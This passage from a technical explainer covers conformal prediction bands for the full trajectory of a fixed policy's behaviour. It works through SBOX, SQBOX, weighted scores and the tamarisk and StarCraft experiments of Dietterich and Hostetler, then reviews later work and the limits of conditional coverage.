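Diquigiovanni and colleagues call s a modulation function. Only its shape matters, because doubling every s_t halves q and leaves the band unchanged. Like the predictor, s must not depend on the calibration runs.

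They compare three modulation functions: a constant, the standard deviation of the training curves at each moment, and a trimmed maximum. To compute the trimmed maximum, they discard roughly the fraction δ of training curves with the largest deviations and take the largest remaining deviation at each moment. They prove that, as the amount of data grows, the trimmed maximum gives a band with no more area than the constant does.

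The table shows the average area of their 90% bands for simulated curves that vary least in the middle. In the last three rows, about 6% of the curves are outliers that vary widely there. Half the curves were used for training and half for calibration.

| Data | Curves | Constant | Standard deviation | Trimmed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 18 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| No outliers | 198 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 0.120 |
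| No outliers | 1,998 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.117 |
| With outliers | 18 | 0.246 | 0.448 | 0.505 |
| With outliers | 198 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
| With outliers | 1,998 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.131 |

With 18 curves, only nine are available for estimating the scale, and a constant width does best. With 198 curves and no outliers, scaling by the standard deviation reduces the band's area by 14%. Outliers cancel this gain because they inflate the standard deviation in the middle, and the trimmed maximum is then slightly better. So an owner with very few runs should probably keep the width constant or use a scale known from elsewhere.

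The area gives every moment equal weight, but the owner may care more about some moments than others. An owner who cares mainly about the final cost can choose beforehand to make s_t smaller at the end, which tightens the limit there and loosens it elsewhere. The owner can also cut impossible values from the band without losing any coverage. Diquigiovanni and colleagues cut negative values from a band for children's growth rates, and a band for a battery's charge could similarly be cut off at 100%.

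### SBOX, step by step

Dietterich and Hostetler developed nearly the same method at about the same time and named it SBOX, for "scaled box". It takes n vectors, here the behaviour vectors of n runs, and works as follows.

1. From the first m runs, compute the mean μ_t and the standard deviation σ_t at each step. If a standard deviation is zero, as when every run starts with a full battery, replace it with the smallest nonzero one.
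2. For each of the other N = n − m runs, compute |b_t − μ_t| / σ_t at every step and keep the largest value as the score.
3. Sort the N scores and let q be the one in position ⌈(1−δ)(N+1)⌉.
4. Report the limits μ_t − qσ_t and μ_t + qσ_t for every step.

For example, suppose a run has three steps, with means 10, 20 and 30 and standard deviations 1, 2 and 4. A calibration run with the values 10.5, 17.2 and 33.2 lies 0.5, 1.4 and 0.8 standard deviations from the means, so its score is the largest of these, 1.4. If nine calibration runs have the scores 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 3.0, then for δ = 0.2 the position is ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, and the eighth score is 2.2.

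| Step | Mean | Standard deviation | Half-width | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 7.8 to 12.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 4.4 | 15.6 to 24.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 8.8 | 21.2 to 38.8 |

A new run stays within all three limits with 80% probability. A run with the values 12, 24 and 39 would count as a miss because it exceeds the last limit by 0.2. The Bonferroni correction could not produce a finite band from these nine runs, since an error level of 0.2/3 per step requires at least 14 runs.

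Dietterich and Hostetler describe SBOX as a special case of the projection method of Lei and colleagues, with the time steps serving as the basic shapes. SBOX keeps every time step, so a brief swerve remains visible. It also avoids estimating a density in 50 dimensions, which would take far more data than estimating 50 means and standard deviations. But SBOX ignores the starting state, so the band is the same whether the battery starts full or nearly empty.

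### How much width the single score saves

Dietterich and Hostetler compared SBOX with the Bonferroni correction on simulated vectors of ten numbers. The numbers followed a normal distribution with variance 1, and every pair had the same correlation, either 0 or 0.9. They ran 100 replications, each with 2,000 training points. They used 50 of these points to estimate the means and standard deviations and the other 1,950 for calibration, then measured the coverage on 5,000 test points.

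With correlation 0, the two methods had similar coverage. For δ = 0.2, ten independent normal variables need limits of 2.29 standard deviations for exact simultaneous coverage, and Bonferroni gives 2.33, which is only slightly wider than necessary. With correlation 0.9, the Bonferroni intervals were 33% wider than those of SBOX and 30% wider than those of SBOXCI, the version that uses an upper confidence bound on the quantile. In four replications out of five, the Bonferroni intervals covered at least 93.7% of the test points, although the target was 80%.

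The advantage was smaller at the strictest error level, where the Bonferroni intervals were 16% wider than SBOX's and 7% wider than SBOXCI's. The paper gives this level as δ = 0.99, which appears to be a typo for 0.01. At 0.01, each of the ten intervals has an error level of 0.001, so its limit is the largest of the 1,950 errors.

The Bonferroni guarantee holds even when violations are not independent, although Dietterich and Hostetler write that the method assumes independence. However, the band is close to the minimum width only when violations are nearly independent. The simulation therefore suggests that a single score helps most with quantities that carry over from step to step, such as cumulative rewards or battery charge. How much it helps over 50 steps depends on the task, and the simulation is only a rough guide because it uses ten equally correlated normal variables.

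### Optimising the weights

Instead of choosing a scale by a rule, Cleaveland and colleagues optimise it. Their score is the largest weighted error,

R = max(a₁R₁, …, a_T R_T),

where R_t is the distance between the predicted and actual state at step t, and the weights a_t are nonnegative and add up to 1. If C is the conformal quantile of this score, the limit on the error at step t is C/a_t. A weight is thus the inverse of a modulation function. They split the calibration runs in two, use one part to find the weights that make the (1−δ) quantile as small as possible, and compute C from the other. Finding the weights is a hard optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, but they prove that a version without those variables has the same optimal value. In case studies with predictions of pedestrians' paths and an F-16's altitude, they report much smaller regions than those of the δ/T correction.

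Minimising C can leave the band wide on average. If w_t = C/a_t is the limit at step t and the weights a_t add up to 1, then C = 1/(1/w₁ + … + 1/w_T). A few very tight limits can therefore make C small even when the other limits are wide. For example, a valid band with limits of 1 and 9 has C = 0.9, while one with limits of 2 and 4 has C ≈ 1.33. Minimising C selects the first band, although its limits add up to 10 instead of 6. An operator who cares about the final step should therefore check the limit there before accepting the weights.

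Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use this score to check whether a learned policy is safe. They predict the robot's state at each future step, surround each prediction with a conformal region, and check that no region contains an unsafe state. They use 100 of their 1,000 calibration runs to fit the weights. They also try the per-step correction, and in most of their tasks they certify essentially the same probability of safety with either method. The per-step correction does better for a drone moving in two dimensions.

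Ma and colleagues explain that the error limits of their trained systems change little over time, so the best weights are nearly equal. That is why weighting helps only a little, but equal weights alone do not make the two methods equivalent. The errors at different steps must also be weakly related, or the safety check must tolerate a somewhat wider band. The safety bound also has a gap, because their theorem assumes that the regions have the promised coverage for every fixed starting state, whereas split conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states.

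### Several behaviours in one band

Separate 90% bands for battery charge and distance travelled would both hold only 81% of the time if their failures were independent, and five such bands would all hold 59% of the time. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data*, solve this as they did for time steps. They take the largest scaled error over all behaviours and all moments as the score:

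R = max_j max_t |b_{j,t} − g_{j,t}| / s_{j,t},

where j numbers the behaviours. One quantile q then gives the limits g_{j,t} ± q·s_{j,t} for every behaviour at once.

Scaling matters more here than with a single behaviour because, as with robustness, the score compares metres with percentage points. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units but does not make the errors equally important to the owner. An owner who wants a tighter limit on the battery can halve only the battery's scale, but this loosens the limits on everything else.

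A poor predictor doesn't harm the coverage here either. Diquigiovanni and colleagues tested bands for two curves at a time, using 18 combinations of data, sample size and model. Some of the models left out a relevant variable or had the wrong form. Across 5,000 repetitions of each combination, the coverage of their 90% bands ranged from 89.3% to 90.7%, even with only nine calibration observations.

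### Every step, most steps or the average step

A band that covers every step has to be wide enough for the worst one, which may make it too wide to be useful. Recent work on neural operators offers weaker guarantees with narrower bands. A neural operator is a neural network that takes one function and returns another. For example, it can take a fluid's initial state and return its flow, and engineers use it as a fast substitute for a numerical simulation. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) distinguishes methods that cover the whole function, methods that cover a chosen share of its points, and methods whose coverage is an average over points and functions. The table shows what each guarantee means for a run of 50 steps.

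| Guarantee at the 90% level | How to calibrate | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| With probability 90%, all steps are inside | One score per run, its largest scaled error | One run in ten leaves the band |
| With probability 90%, at least 90% of the steps are inside | One score per run, the 45th smallest of its 50 scaled errors | Every run leaves the band at five steps |
| On average, 90% of all steps in all runs are inside | Pool the errors from all steps and runs | Every run leaves at five steps, or one run in ten is outside throughout |

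Stent and Boullé prove the guarantee for a fraction 1 − γ of a function's points. They divide the error at each point by an estimate of its size. The function's score is the smallest value that at least a fraction 1 − γ of these scaled errors do not exceed, and the usual conformal quantile of the scores determines the band's width. If γ is less than 1/50 in a run of 50 steps, the score is the largest scaled error and the guarantee covers every step. They report that in experiments on two kinds of fluid flow, their bands were consistently narrower than those from existing corrections and kept the intended coverage.

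Five steps outside the band might not matter for a temperature map, but they could matter a great deal if the robot is crossing a road at the time. Stent and Boullé prove their result for any weighting of the points. If a step carries more than a share γ of the total weight, a run that leaves the band at that step can't meet the requirement. An operator could therefore give the final step that much weight and still tolerate a few misses earlier.

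### Between the time steps

A band calculated from 50 recorded values covers only those 50 moments. That is enough for the tamarisk model, in which nothing happens between steps, but a robot keeps moving. If it walks at up to one metre per second and records its distance from a staircase every ten seconds, it can get five metres closer to the stairs and come back between two records, and the recorded values won't include that movement.

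The continuous-time theorem of Diquigiovanni and colleagues covers every moment, but it requires a complete curve for each calibration run. Their growth data had measurements six months to a year apart at the ages they studied, and they fitted smooth curves to these measurements. The guarantee therefore applies to the fitted curves, so a growth spurt that the fitting smoothed away would not count as a miss.

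Neural operators raise the same problem. Stent and Boullé give one theorem for the whole continuum and another for a fixed grid, but they note that the continuum score may not be computable from finitely many values. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025) extends a guarantee from a grid to the underlying function. According to Stent and Boullé, this requires a bilipschitz discretisation, meaning the distance between two functions must match the distance between their grid values up to fixed factors. The condition fails for two functions that differ only by a tall spike between grid points.

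Calibrating on several grids does not remove the problem either. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) describes a method of this kind. Its coverage carries over to a new grid only if the calibration grid contained all of the new grid's points, and it gives no guarantee for the function itself. Another method compares the neural operator with a trusted numerical solver, but this requires knowing the true equations, which are not known for a walk across campus.

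A robot's owner can often use simpler facts. If the records are Δ seconds apart, every moment is within Δ/2 seconds of a record. If the behaviour also can't change faster than L per second, widening each limit by LΔ/2 covers the time between records. In the staircase example, this adds five metres. A quantity that only falls, such as the charge of a battery in use, lies between its values at the two neighbouring records and needs no extra margin. If the sensor runs continuously, the owner can record the smallest distance from the stairs since the last record instead of the current distance. The band then covers the closest approach in every interval.

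## Making the band depend on the starting state

SBOX gives every starting state the same band. Predicting the run from its starting state would move the band up or down but leave its width unchanged, even though a trip through snow is harder to predict than one on a clear morning and so needs a wider band. Dietterich and Hostetler predict the lower and upper edges of the band separately, so both its position and its width can depend on the starting state.

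### Predicting a quantile instead of an average

Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome for a given starting state. Quantile regression estimates a quantile, such as the delivery time that 95% of runs from that state stay below. If the owner fits one function to the 5% quantile and another to the 95% quantile, the two functions give an interval for each starting state, which is wider where outcomes are less predictable.

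Many quantile regression methods find the function by minimising the pinball loss. For an actual value y, a prediction ŷ and a quantile level α, the loss is

α(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and (1 − α)(ŷ − y) otherwise.

With α = 0.95, each minute of underprediction adds 0.95 to the loss, and each minute of overprediction adds 0.05. Raising ŷ slightly therefore reduces the expected loss in proportion to 0.95 times the probability that Y lies above ŷ, and increases it in proportion to 0.05 times the probability that Y lies below ŷ. The two effects balance when 95% of outcomes lie below ŷ, so the 95% quantile minimizes the expected loss.

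Dietterich and Hostetler use a quantile regression forest, which doesn't minimise this loss. Each of the forest's many decision trees sorts the training runs into small groups with similar starting states. For a new starting state, the forest finds the matching group in each tree and takes the quantile of the outcomes in those groups.

Both methods estimate the quantiles from limited data, so the estimates can be wrong. Suppose the training runs include 12 snowy mornings, and the owner uses the slowest delivery time among them as the 95% quantile for snow. There is a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that all 12 times lie below the true quantile, which makes the limit too low. For some models and under some conditions, the estimates approach the true quantiles with more data, but this does not guarantee the coverage for any particular number of runs. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson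 and Candès, 2019) cites experiments by other researchers in which neural network intervals meant to have 95% coverage had anything from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the networks' settings.

### Correcting the interval with calibration runs

Romano and colleagues treat the fitted interval as a first guess and correct it by conformal prediction. They fit the lower and upper quantile functions, q_lo and q_hi, on the training set. Each calibration run then gets the score

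E = max{q_lo(X) − Y, Y − q_hi(X)}.

The score E is the distance from the outcome to the nearer limit of the interval, taken as positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(1−δ)(N+1)⌉ as before. The corrected interval runs from q_lo(x) − q to q_hi(x) + q.

Suppose the fitted interval is 20 to 26 minutes for a clear morning and 25 to 55 for a snowy one. A snowy run of 58 minutes scores 3, and a snowy run of 50 minutes scores −5. If q is 2, the intervals become 18 to 28 and 23 to 57 minutes. If the fitted intervals were too wide, q might be −1, and they would shrink to 21 to 25 and 26 to 54.

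A new outcome lies in the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most q, so the rank argument for absolute errors applies unchanged, however inaccurate the quantile functions are.

Romano and colleagues tested the correction on 11 standard datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 20 times and aiming for 90% coverage. They also tested an older way of varying the width, which predicts the average outcome and typical error size for each case, then divides each error by its predicted size. The table shows the intervals' average length, divided by the average absolute value of the outcome, and their average coverage.

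| Method | Length, forests | Coverage, forests | Length, neural networks | Coverage, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, constant width | 2.24 | 89.99% | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Average prediction, errors scaled by predicted size | 1.82 | 89.95% | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile regression, corrected | 1.41 | 90.33% | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile regression, uncorrected | 2.23 | 92.62% | 1.49 | 88.51% |

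The corrected quantile intervals from forests are 37% shorter than the constant-width ones and 23% shorter than those with scaled errors. Romano and colleagues attribute the second difference to the older scaled-error method learning the size of the errors from the training set, where the predictor has already made them small. A neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly leaves hardly any errors to learn from, whereas quantile regression learns the spread of the outcomes directly.

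The correction also shortened the intervals from forests, which were wider than necessary without it. Part of that gain came from tuning, because Romano and colleagues used the training data to choose which quantiles to fit. The best pair was usually closer together than 5% and 95%, and the conformal correction then widened the intervals to reach the target coverage. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) compared the method with another way of combining conformal prediction and quantile regression, and found that the intervals of Romano and colleagues were typically narrower.

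A single correction q controls the total error rate but not how the errors are split between the two sides. An owner who wants at most 2% of deliveries to be later than the upper limit can compute a separate correction for each side, with error levels that add up to δ. In the experiments with neural networks, using separate corrections with a 5% error level on each side increased the average interval length from 1.40 to 1.58.

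### SQBOX, step by step

Dietterich and Hostetler combine this correction with the single score of SBOX and call the result SQBOX, for "scaled quantile box". It uses an error level δ for the finished band and a looser level δ′ for the quantile regressions. The steps are as follows.

1. Using the first l runs, fit two functions of the starting state for each time step t: q_lo,t for the δ′/2 quantile of b_t, and q_hi,t for the 1 − δ′/2 quantile. Together, their values for one starting state form an inner band.
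2. For every other run, compute the exceedance at each step, x_t = max{0, q_lo,t − b_t, b_t − q_hi,t}, with the limits for that run's own starting state. The exceedance is the amount by which the run lies outside the inner band, or zero if it lies inside.
3. Using the next m runs, compute a scale σ_t for each step, the square root of the average squared exceedance. Replace any zero with the smallest nonzero scale.
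4. For each of the remaining N runs, divide the exceedances by the scales and keep the largest result as the run's score.
5. Sort the N scores and let β be the one in position ⌈(1−δ)(N+1)⌉.
6. For a new starting state, report the limits q_lo,t − βσ_t and q_hi,t + βσ_t at every step.

For example, a three-step run from a given starting state might have quantile limits of 8 to 12, 15 to 24 and 20 to 36, and scales of 0.5, 1 and 2. A calibration run from this starting state with the values 11, 24.8 and 38.5 has exceedances of 0, 0.8 and 2.5. Dividing these by the scales gives 0, 0.8 and 1.25, so the run's score is 1.25. If β is 1.5, the band is as follows.

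| Step | Quantile limits | Scale | Correction | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 12 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 7.25 to 12.75 |
| 2 | 15 to 24 | 1 | 1.5 | 13.5 to 25.5 |
| 3 | 20 to 36 | 2 | 3 | 17 to 39 |

The proof is nearly the same as the one for SBOX. The quantile functions come from the first l runs and the scales from the next m, so both are fixed before the calibration runs are used. The scores of the calibration runs and the new run are therefore exchangeable, and the new run's score is at most β with probability at least 1 − δ. This score is the run's largest scaled exceedance, so it is at most β exactly when the run lies no more than βσ_t outside the quantile limits at every step t, which means that the whole run lies inside the band.

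### Why the quantiles use a looser level

The scores in SQBOX are exceedances, so unlike the score of Romano and colleagues, they can't be negative. β is therefore zero or more, and the correction can widen the inner band but can't narrow it.

This matters if the inner band is already too wide. Suppose the owner wants 80% coverage and has 99 calibration runs, of which 85 stay inside the inner band at every step. Those 85 runs all have a score of zero, so the 80th smallest score is also zero. The owner gets the inner band unchanged, with coverage of about 85%.

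In preliminary experiments, Dietterich and Hostetler set δ′ = δ and found that many exceedances were zero, which left too little data to estimate the scales σ_t. With 100 runs for scaling and accurate quantile limits, setting δ′ = 0.01 leaves an average of one run outside the limits at a given step, and that run alone determines the scale. Setting δ′ = 0.2 raises the average to about 20 runs.

They recommend making δ′ large enough that most exceedances are nonzero. Following that advice at each step separately would require a δ′ above 0.5, but their own experiments use 0.2, at which accurate limits would leave about four in five exceedances at zero. It is probably better to apply the advice to whole runs, by checking that most calibration runs leave the inner band at some point, or at least that clearly more than a fraction δ of them do. An owner could also drop the zero from the definition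 of the score, as in the method for single numbers. The proof would still hold and β could be negative, but the scales would still need a sensible estimate.

### Which part responds to the starting state

The quantile limits depend on the starting state, but the corrections βσ_t are the same for every start. In the example, an easier starting state might have quantile limits of 9 to 10, 17 to 19 and 25 to 28. SQBOX adds the same 0.75, 1.5 and 3 on each side, which gives 8.25 to 10.75, 15.5 to 20.5 and 22 to 31. At the last step, the quantile regressions estimate more than five times as much uncertainty for the hard start as for the easy one (widths of 16 and 3). The finished band is only 2.4 times as wide for the hard start (22 against 9), because both widths include the same 6 units of correction.

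Dietterich and Hostetler call such a band "semi-conditional". The band depends on the starting state, but its coverage is still marginal. An operator who sees a 90% band drawn for this morning's conditions could easily make the mistake of thinking that the 90% coverage holds for this morning specifically.

The choice of δ′ affects how much the band adapts to the starting state. A large δ′ makes the inner band narrow, so most of the final width comes from the correction, which does not depend on the starting state. With a small δ′, the quantile regressions determine more of the width, but they have to estimate extreme quantiles from few examples, which makes the scales unreliable.

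### The tamarisk experiment

The first experiment simulates a river invaded by tamarisk, an invasive tree that has spread along rivers in the western United States since the late 19th century. The river has seven stretches, called edges, which form a tree-shaped network where smaller branches join larger ones. Each edge is empty, occupied by a native tree or invaded by a tamarisk. At each of 50 time steps, the manager can do nothing on an edge, plant a native tree, kill a tamarisk or replace it with a native tree. Every action costs money, every invaded edge adds a further cost, and a budget limits spending per step.

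The fixed policy follows a list of priorities. It first plants native trees on empty edges in the middle of the network to stop tamarisk from settling there. It then kills tamarisk at the top, because upstream trees spread their seeds most effectively. Next it plants at the bottom, then clears and replants the middle, and finally clears and replants the bottom. The behaviour is the cumulative reward, which can only fall.

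Each edge starts in one of its three conditions with equal probability, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible starting states. Dietterich and Hostetler simulated 9,000 runs and set 5,000 aside for testing. They tried training and calibration sets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 runs each. Even the largest training set has less than one run per starting state on average, so the quantile regressions had to rely on runs from similar starting states. The regressions used forests of 1,000 trees with at least 20 runs in each group.

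The four sizes and four error levels (0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01) give 16 cases. In each, Dietterich and Hostetler compared SQBOX with quantile regression alone and with SQBOXCI, the variant that uses an upper confidence bound for β.

The bands for individual rivers changed with the starting state, as they should. For a river with one tamarisk and six native trees, the band predicted a small total cost. For one with four tamarisks and three native trees, the band was much wider, because seeds spread largely at random. In the run from that state, two tamarisks died and native trees replaced them unaided, so the manager had to kill two tamarisks instead of four.

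A third river started with six tamarisks and one native tree. During the run, tamarisks replaced six native trees that died, and the manager had to treat one edge four times before the last tamarisk was gone at step 12. The cumulative cost left the band at step 6 and ended well outside it. The error level allows for some runs like this, no matter how high their cost.

### The StarCraft experiment

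In the StarCraft 2 battles, a Blue team of 5 to 20 units faces a Red team of 5 to 10, with each size in those ranges equally likely. The fixed policy sends all Blue units towards the Red team. Once they meet, at about step 5, the game's rules control the fighting. The behaviour is again the cumulative reward, measured here over 57 steps as Red's losses minus Blue's, plus the noise that prevents ties.

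Red can receive reinforcements at step 14. The simulator first draws a maximum between 0 and 15, then draws the actual number between 0 and that maximum. Red gets no reinforcements in about 21% of battles and ten or more in about 9%. The starting state contains no information about the number, so no method could narrow the band by predicting it.

Dietterich and Hostetler used the same data sizes, error levels and forest settings as for tamarisk, and also tested on 5,000 runs. Their 90% bands for three battles show how little the starting state can help here. The band for the cumulative reward ran from −6 to +12 with 6 Blue units against 5 Red, from −7 to +13 with 9 against 9, and from −6 to +14 with 18 against 6. In the first battle, −6 is the worst possible result, in which Blue loses every unit and destroys no Red ones, so apart from the added noise the lower limit excludes nothing. All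 three bands allow both a clear defeat and a clear victory, although Blue decisively won the 18-against-6 battle and lost the 9-against-9 one.

### How often the bands reached their target

The table shows in how many of the 16 cases each method reached its target coverage of 1 − δ for whole runs.

| Method | Tamarisk | StarCraft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression alone | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
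| SQBOX | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| SQBOXCI | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Quantile regression alone gives a pointwise band, so even perfectly estimated quantiles would usually cover fewer than 1 − δ of whole runs. The comparison confirms that an operator can't use uncorrected quantiles as a band for whole runs, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from poor estimates and how much from having 50 points at which a run can leave the band.

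Dietterich and Hostetler count a target as reached if the upper end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval for the coverage is above 1 − δ. This rule is lenient, since an observed coverage of 89% still passes with 5,000 test runs and δ = 0.1.

Even so, the six successes of SQBOX in StarCraft don't contradict its guarantee, which holds only on average. With δ = 0.1 and the smallest calibration set, which has 150 scores, a method that works exactly as promised would fail this test about three times in ten because of an unlucky calibration set. Six out of 16 is still low, but if the same runs were used for all four error levels, one unlucky set could cause several failures. Repeating each case with many calibration sets would have shown whether the guarantee holds.

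SQBOXCI allows for unlucky calibration sets, and it passed everywhere. For tamarisk, Dietterich and Hostetler prefer ordinary SQBOX, because it also passed everywhere and its bands are narrower. They could check that SQBOX passed only because they had 5,000 test runs, which an owner with a few hundred can't do. The StarCraft results are a good reason to accept SQBOXCI's wider band when a miss would be serious.

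### How wide the bands were

The average width of the SQBOX bands grew rapidly for tamarisk as δ fell from 0.20 to 0.01. It grew much less for StarCraft, even though the published StarCraft widths are for SQBOXCI, the wider variant. Dietterich and Hostetler attribute the difference to the larger role of chance in the tamarisk problem. A few rivers are reinvaded repeatedly, and a 99% band has to include most of them.

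Because δ′ stayed at 0.2 for every δ, the inner band was the same in each case and all the extra width came from the correction. The stricter bands therefore adapt less to the starting state. At δ = 0.01, a river with hardly any tamarisk gets the same large correction as one that is overrun with it. An owner who needs 99% coverage could try a smaller δ′, if there are enough scaling runs to estimate the exceedances.

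More data made the bands tighter in both problems. Dietterich and Hostetler give two reasons for this in the tamarisk problem. The tree's group size is fixed at 20, so with more runs the starting states within each group are more alike and their outcomes vary less. A larger calibration set also reduces the effect of rounding the position k up to a whole number.

For StarCraft, they suspect the fixed group size is the main cause, but they also report that the quantile regressions themselves did not tighten, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect was strongest for SQBOXCI, whose safety margin shrinks as the calibration set grows, so the margin seems the more likely cause.

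The bands can also look ragged, because a separate forest predicts each time step and nothing keeps the limits at neighbouring steps close together. Dietterich and Hostetler suggest functional quantile regression, which predicts the quantiles of a whole curve at once. Tamarisk has an easier fix because its cumulative reward can only fall. An upper limit at one step therefore also holds at all later steps, and a lower limit also holds at all earlier ones. The owner can use the tightest limit that applies at each step, and every run that stayed inside the ragged band will also be inside the smoother one.

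### Bounding the total exceedance

Dietterich and Hostetler also offer a different guarantee, in which the operator sees the uncorrected quantile limits and an upper bound on the total amount by which the run will exceed them. The score of a run is the sum of its exceedances over all steps, and the bound is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. In the three-step example, the run with exceedances of 0, 0.8 and 2.5 has a score of 3.3.

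The method needs no scales, so all the runs left after fitting can be used for calibration. The quantile regressions use δ itself instead of a looser δ′ because the aim is now to keep the exceedances small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total exceedance of the next run is at most the bound.

For tamarisk, the bound reached its target coverage in all 16 cases, with or without the extra confidence margin. For StarCraft, it did so in 9 of the 16 cases without the margin and in all 16 with it. The bounds differed much more in size than in coverage.

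| Error level δ | Tamarisk | StarCraft 2, with the confidence margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 | below 10 | mostly 1 to 3 |
| 0.01 | 22 to 414 | up to 25 |

If the bound is 2, the operator can read the quantile limits almost as if they were the band. A bound of 414 makes the limits nearly useless, because the run could be about 8 units outside them at each of the 50 steps, or much further outside for part of the time. The bound also doesn't show when the excess occurs or whether it is on the harmful side.

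This is worse for the cumulative reward. If a stretch of low rewards early in the run pushes the total 8 units below the lower limit and it stays there, the same 8 units count again at every later step. A total exceedance is easier to interpret for a behaviour such as the immediate reward, where each step adds only its own exceedance.

Dietterich and Hostetler conclude that at δ = 0.01 the quantile regressions no longer represent the policy's behaviour faithfully. At that level, the forests have to estimate the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles for each kind of starting state. In a training set of 250 runs, only one or two should lie above the 99.5% quantile at a given step, and a group of 20 similar runs will usually contain none. SQBOX avoids this by fitting moderate quantiles and leaving the extremes to the conformal correction, but its bands are wider as a result.

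### Later methods

Much of the later work comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control engineering that computes the set of states a system can reach within a given time. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh train a neural network to predict the whole trajectory from the starting state. They compute the set of all trajectories the network could predict for a range of starting states, then widen that set by a conformal margin. Like SBOX, their method scores each run by its largest weighted error.

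Hashemi and colleagues mainly improve how the network is trained. Minimising the average squared error can leave a few runs with very large errors, and those runs determine the margin. Hashemi's team instead minimises a chosen quantile of the error, which is closer to what the conformal step measures. The network also learns the weights for the different steps and state variables during training, so setting them uses no calibration runs. The method bounds the robot's full state, such as its position and speed, and can allow for a limited difference between the simulator and the real system. The prediction depends on the starting state, but the conformal margin around it is the same for every start, whereas the quantile regressions in SQBOX can narrow the band for an easy one.

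A single network that predicts a long trajectory can become so large that engineers can't compute its reachable set accurately and have to use a looser approximation. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) proposes using several small networks instead, each mapping the starting state to one part of the trajectory.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) addresses the risk of an unlucky calibration set by replacing the average guarantee with one that holds with a chosen confidence over the draw of the calibration runs. SQBOXCI is meant to achieve the same property heuristically. As with SBOX, the number of calibration runs needed does not grow with the length of the run. The guarantee also applies only to the policy that produced the data.

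Other researchers have returned to bounding one number, the total reward. Dietterich and Hostetler had suggested that conformal prediction might calibrate the quantiles of distributional reinforcement learning. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks without a fixed end. The total reward of such a task is a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Nobody can observe the complete sum, so the method adds up the first k recorded rewards and draws the rest at random from the learned distribution. With γ = 0.9 and k = 20, the randomly drawn part has about 12% of the total weight.

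This allows learning from fragments of runs, which SQBOX can't do. However, steps from the same run are not exchangeable, and Gan and colleagues restore exchangeability only approximately, by sampling steps at random from the stored runs. Their coverage result is therefore asymptotic and depends on how good the learned distribution is. Their interval is the predicted value plus or minus a constant, so its width doesn't vary with the starting state unless the user chooses a different score.

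*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) builds on Dietterich and Hostetler's work to predict a new policy's return from runs of an old one. According to Gan and colleagues, the method weights each run by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce it, and works badly for long tasks because the weights multiply at every step. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of the 50 actions in a run, that run counts about 9,100 times as much as a run that both policies are equally likely to produce.

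*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) instead presents a method that predicts the probability that the policy will reach a behaviour target stated by the operator.

A band whose coverage holds for the present state, not only on average, would be more valuable to an operator than any of these improvements. Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, come close to this for a single number that follows a Markov process. They estimate the distribution of the next value given the most recent ones, use it to convert the recorded series into nearly independent numbers, and apply conformal prediction to those numbers. Under certain conditions on the process, the coverage for a given present state approaches 1 − δ as the series gets longer. But the process must be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and the interval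 covers only the next step.

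## Finding starting states where the guarantee fails

Suppose it snows on 5% of mornings and the owner's 90% band fails on all of them. If the band also fails on 5.3% of the other mornings, it fails on about 10% of mornings overall, so the guarantee still holds. But the owner can't rely on the 90% figure when sending the robot out in snow.

SQBOX guarantees only marginal coverage. Conditional coverage, the coverage for one starting state, is 0% in the snow in this example and about 95% on other mornings. Dietterich and Hostetler point out that the guarantee would still hold if the band failed for every state in a region with total probability δ and never failed elsewhere. In their slides, they call the guarantee misleading if the failures are concentrated in one region, but see no serious problem if they are scattered.

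The owner's band is also wider than it needs to be in states where it rarely fails, such as clear mornings. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups can be unhappy with the 5% figure. The women's prediction sets are larger than necessary.

### What no method can guarantee

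Vovk proves that, for a numerical outcome, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every starting state, whatever the distribution of the runs. A method with this guarantee must, with probability at least 1 − δ, report a set of infinite length for almost every starting state that has probability zero on its own.

For example, suppose the starting state includes the exact battery charge. No calibration run will have started with precisely this morning's charge. Imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that deliveries take days when the starting charge is within a tiny range around this morning's. The calibration runs would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so a method that promises 90% coverage for every starting state in every possible world has to allow for deliveries that take days, or even longer.

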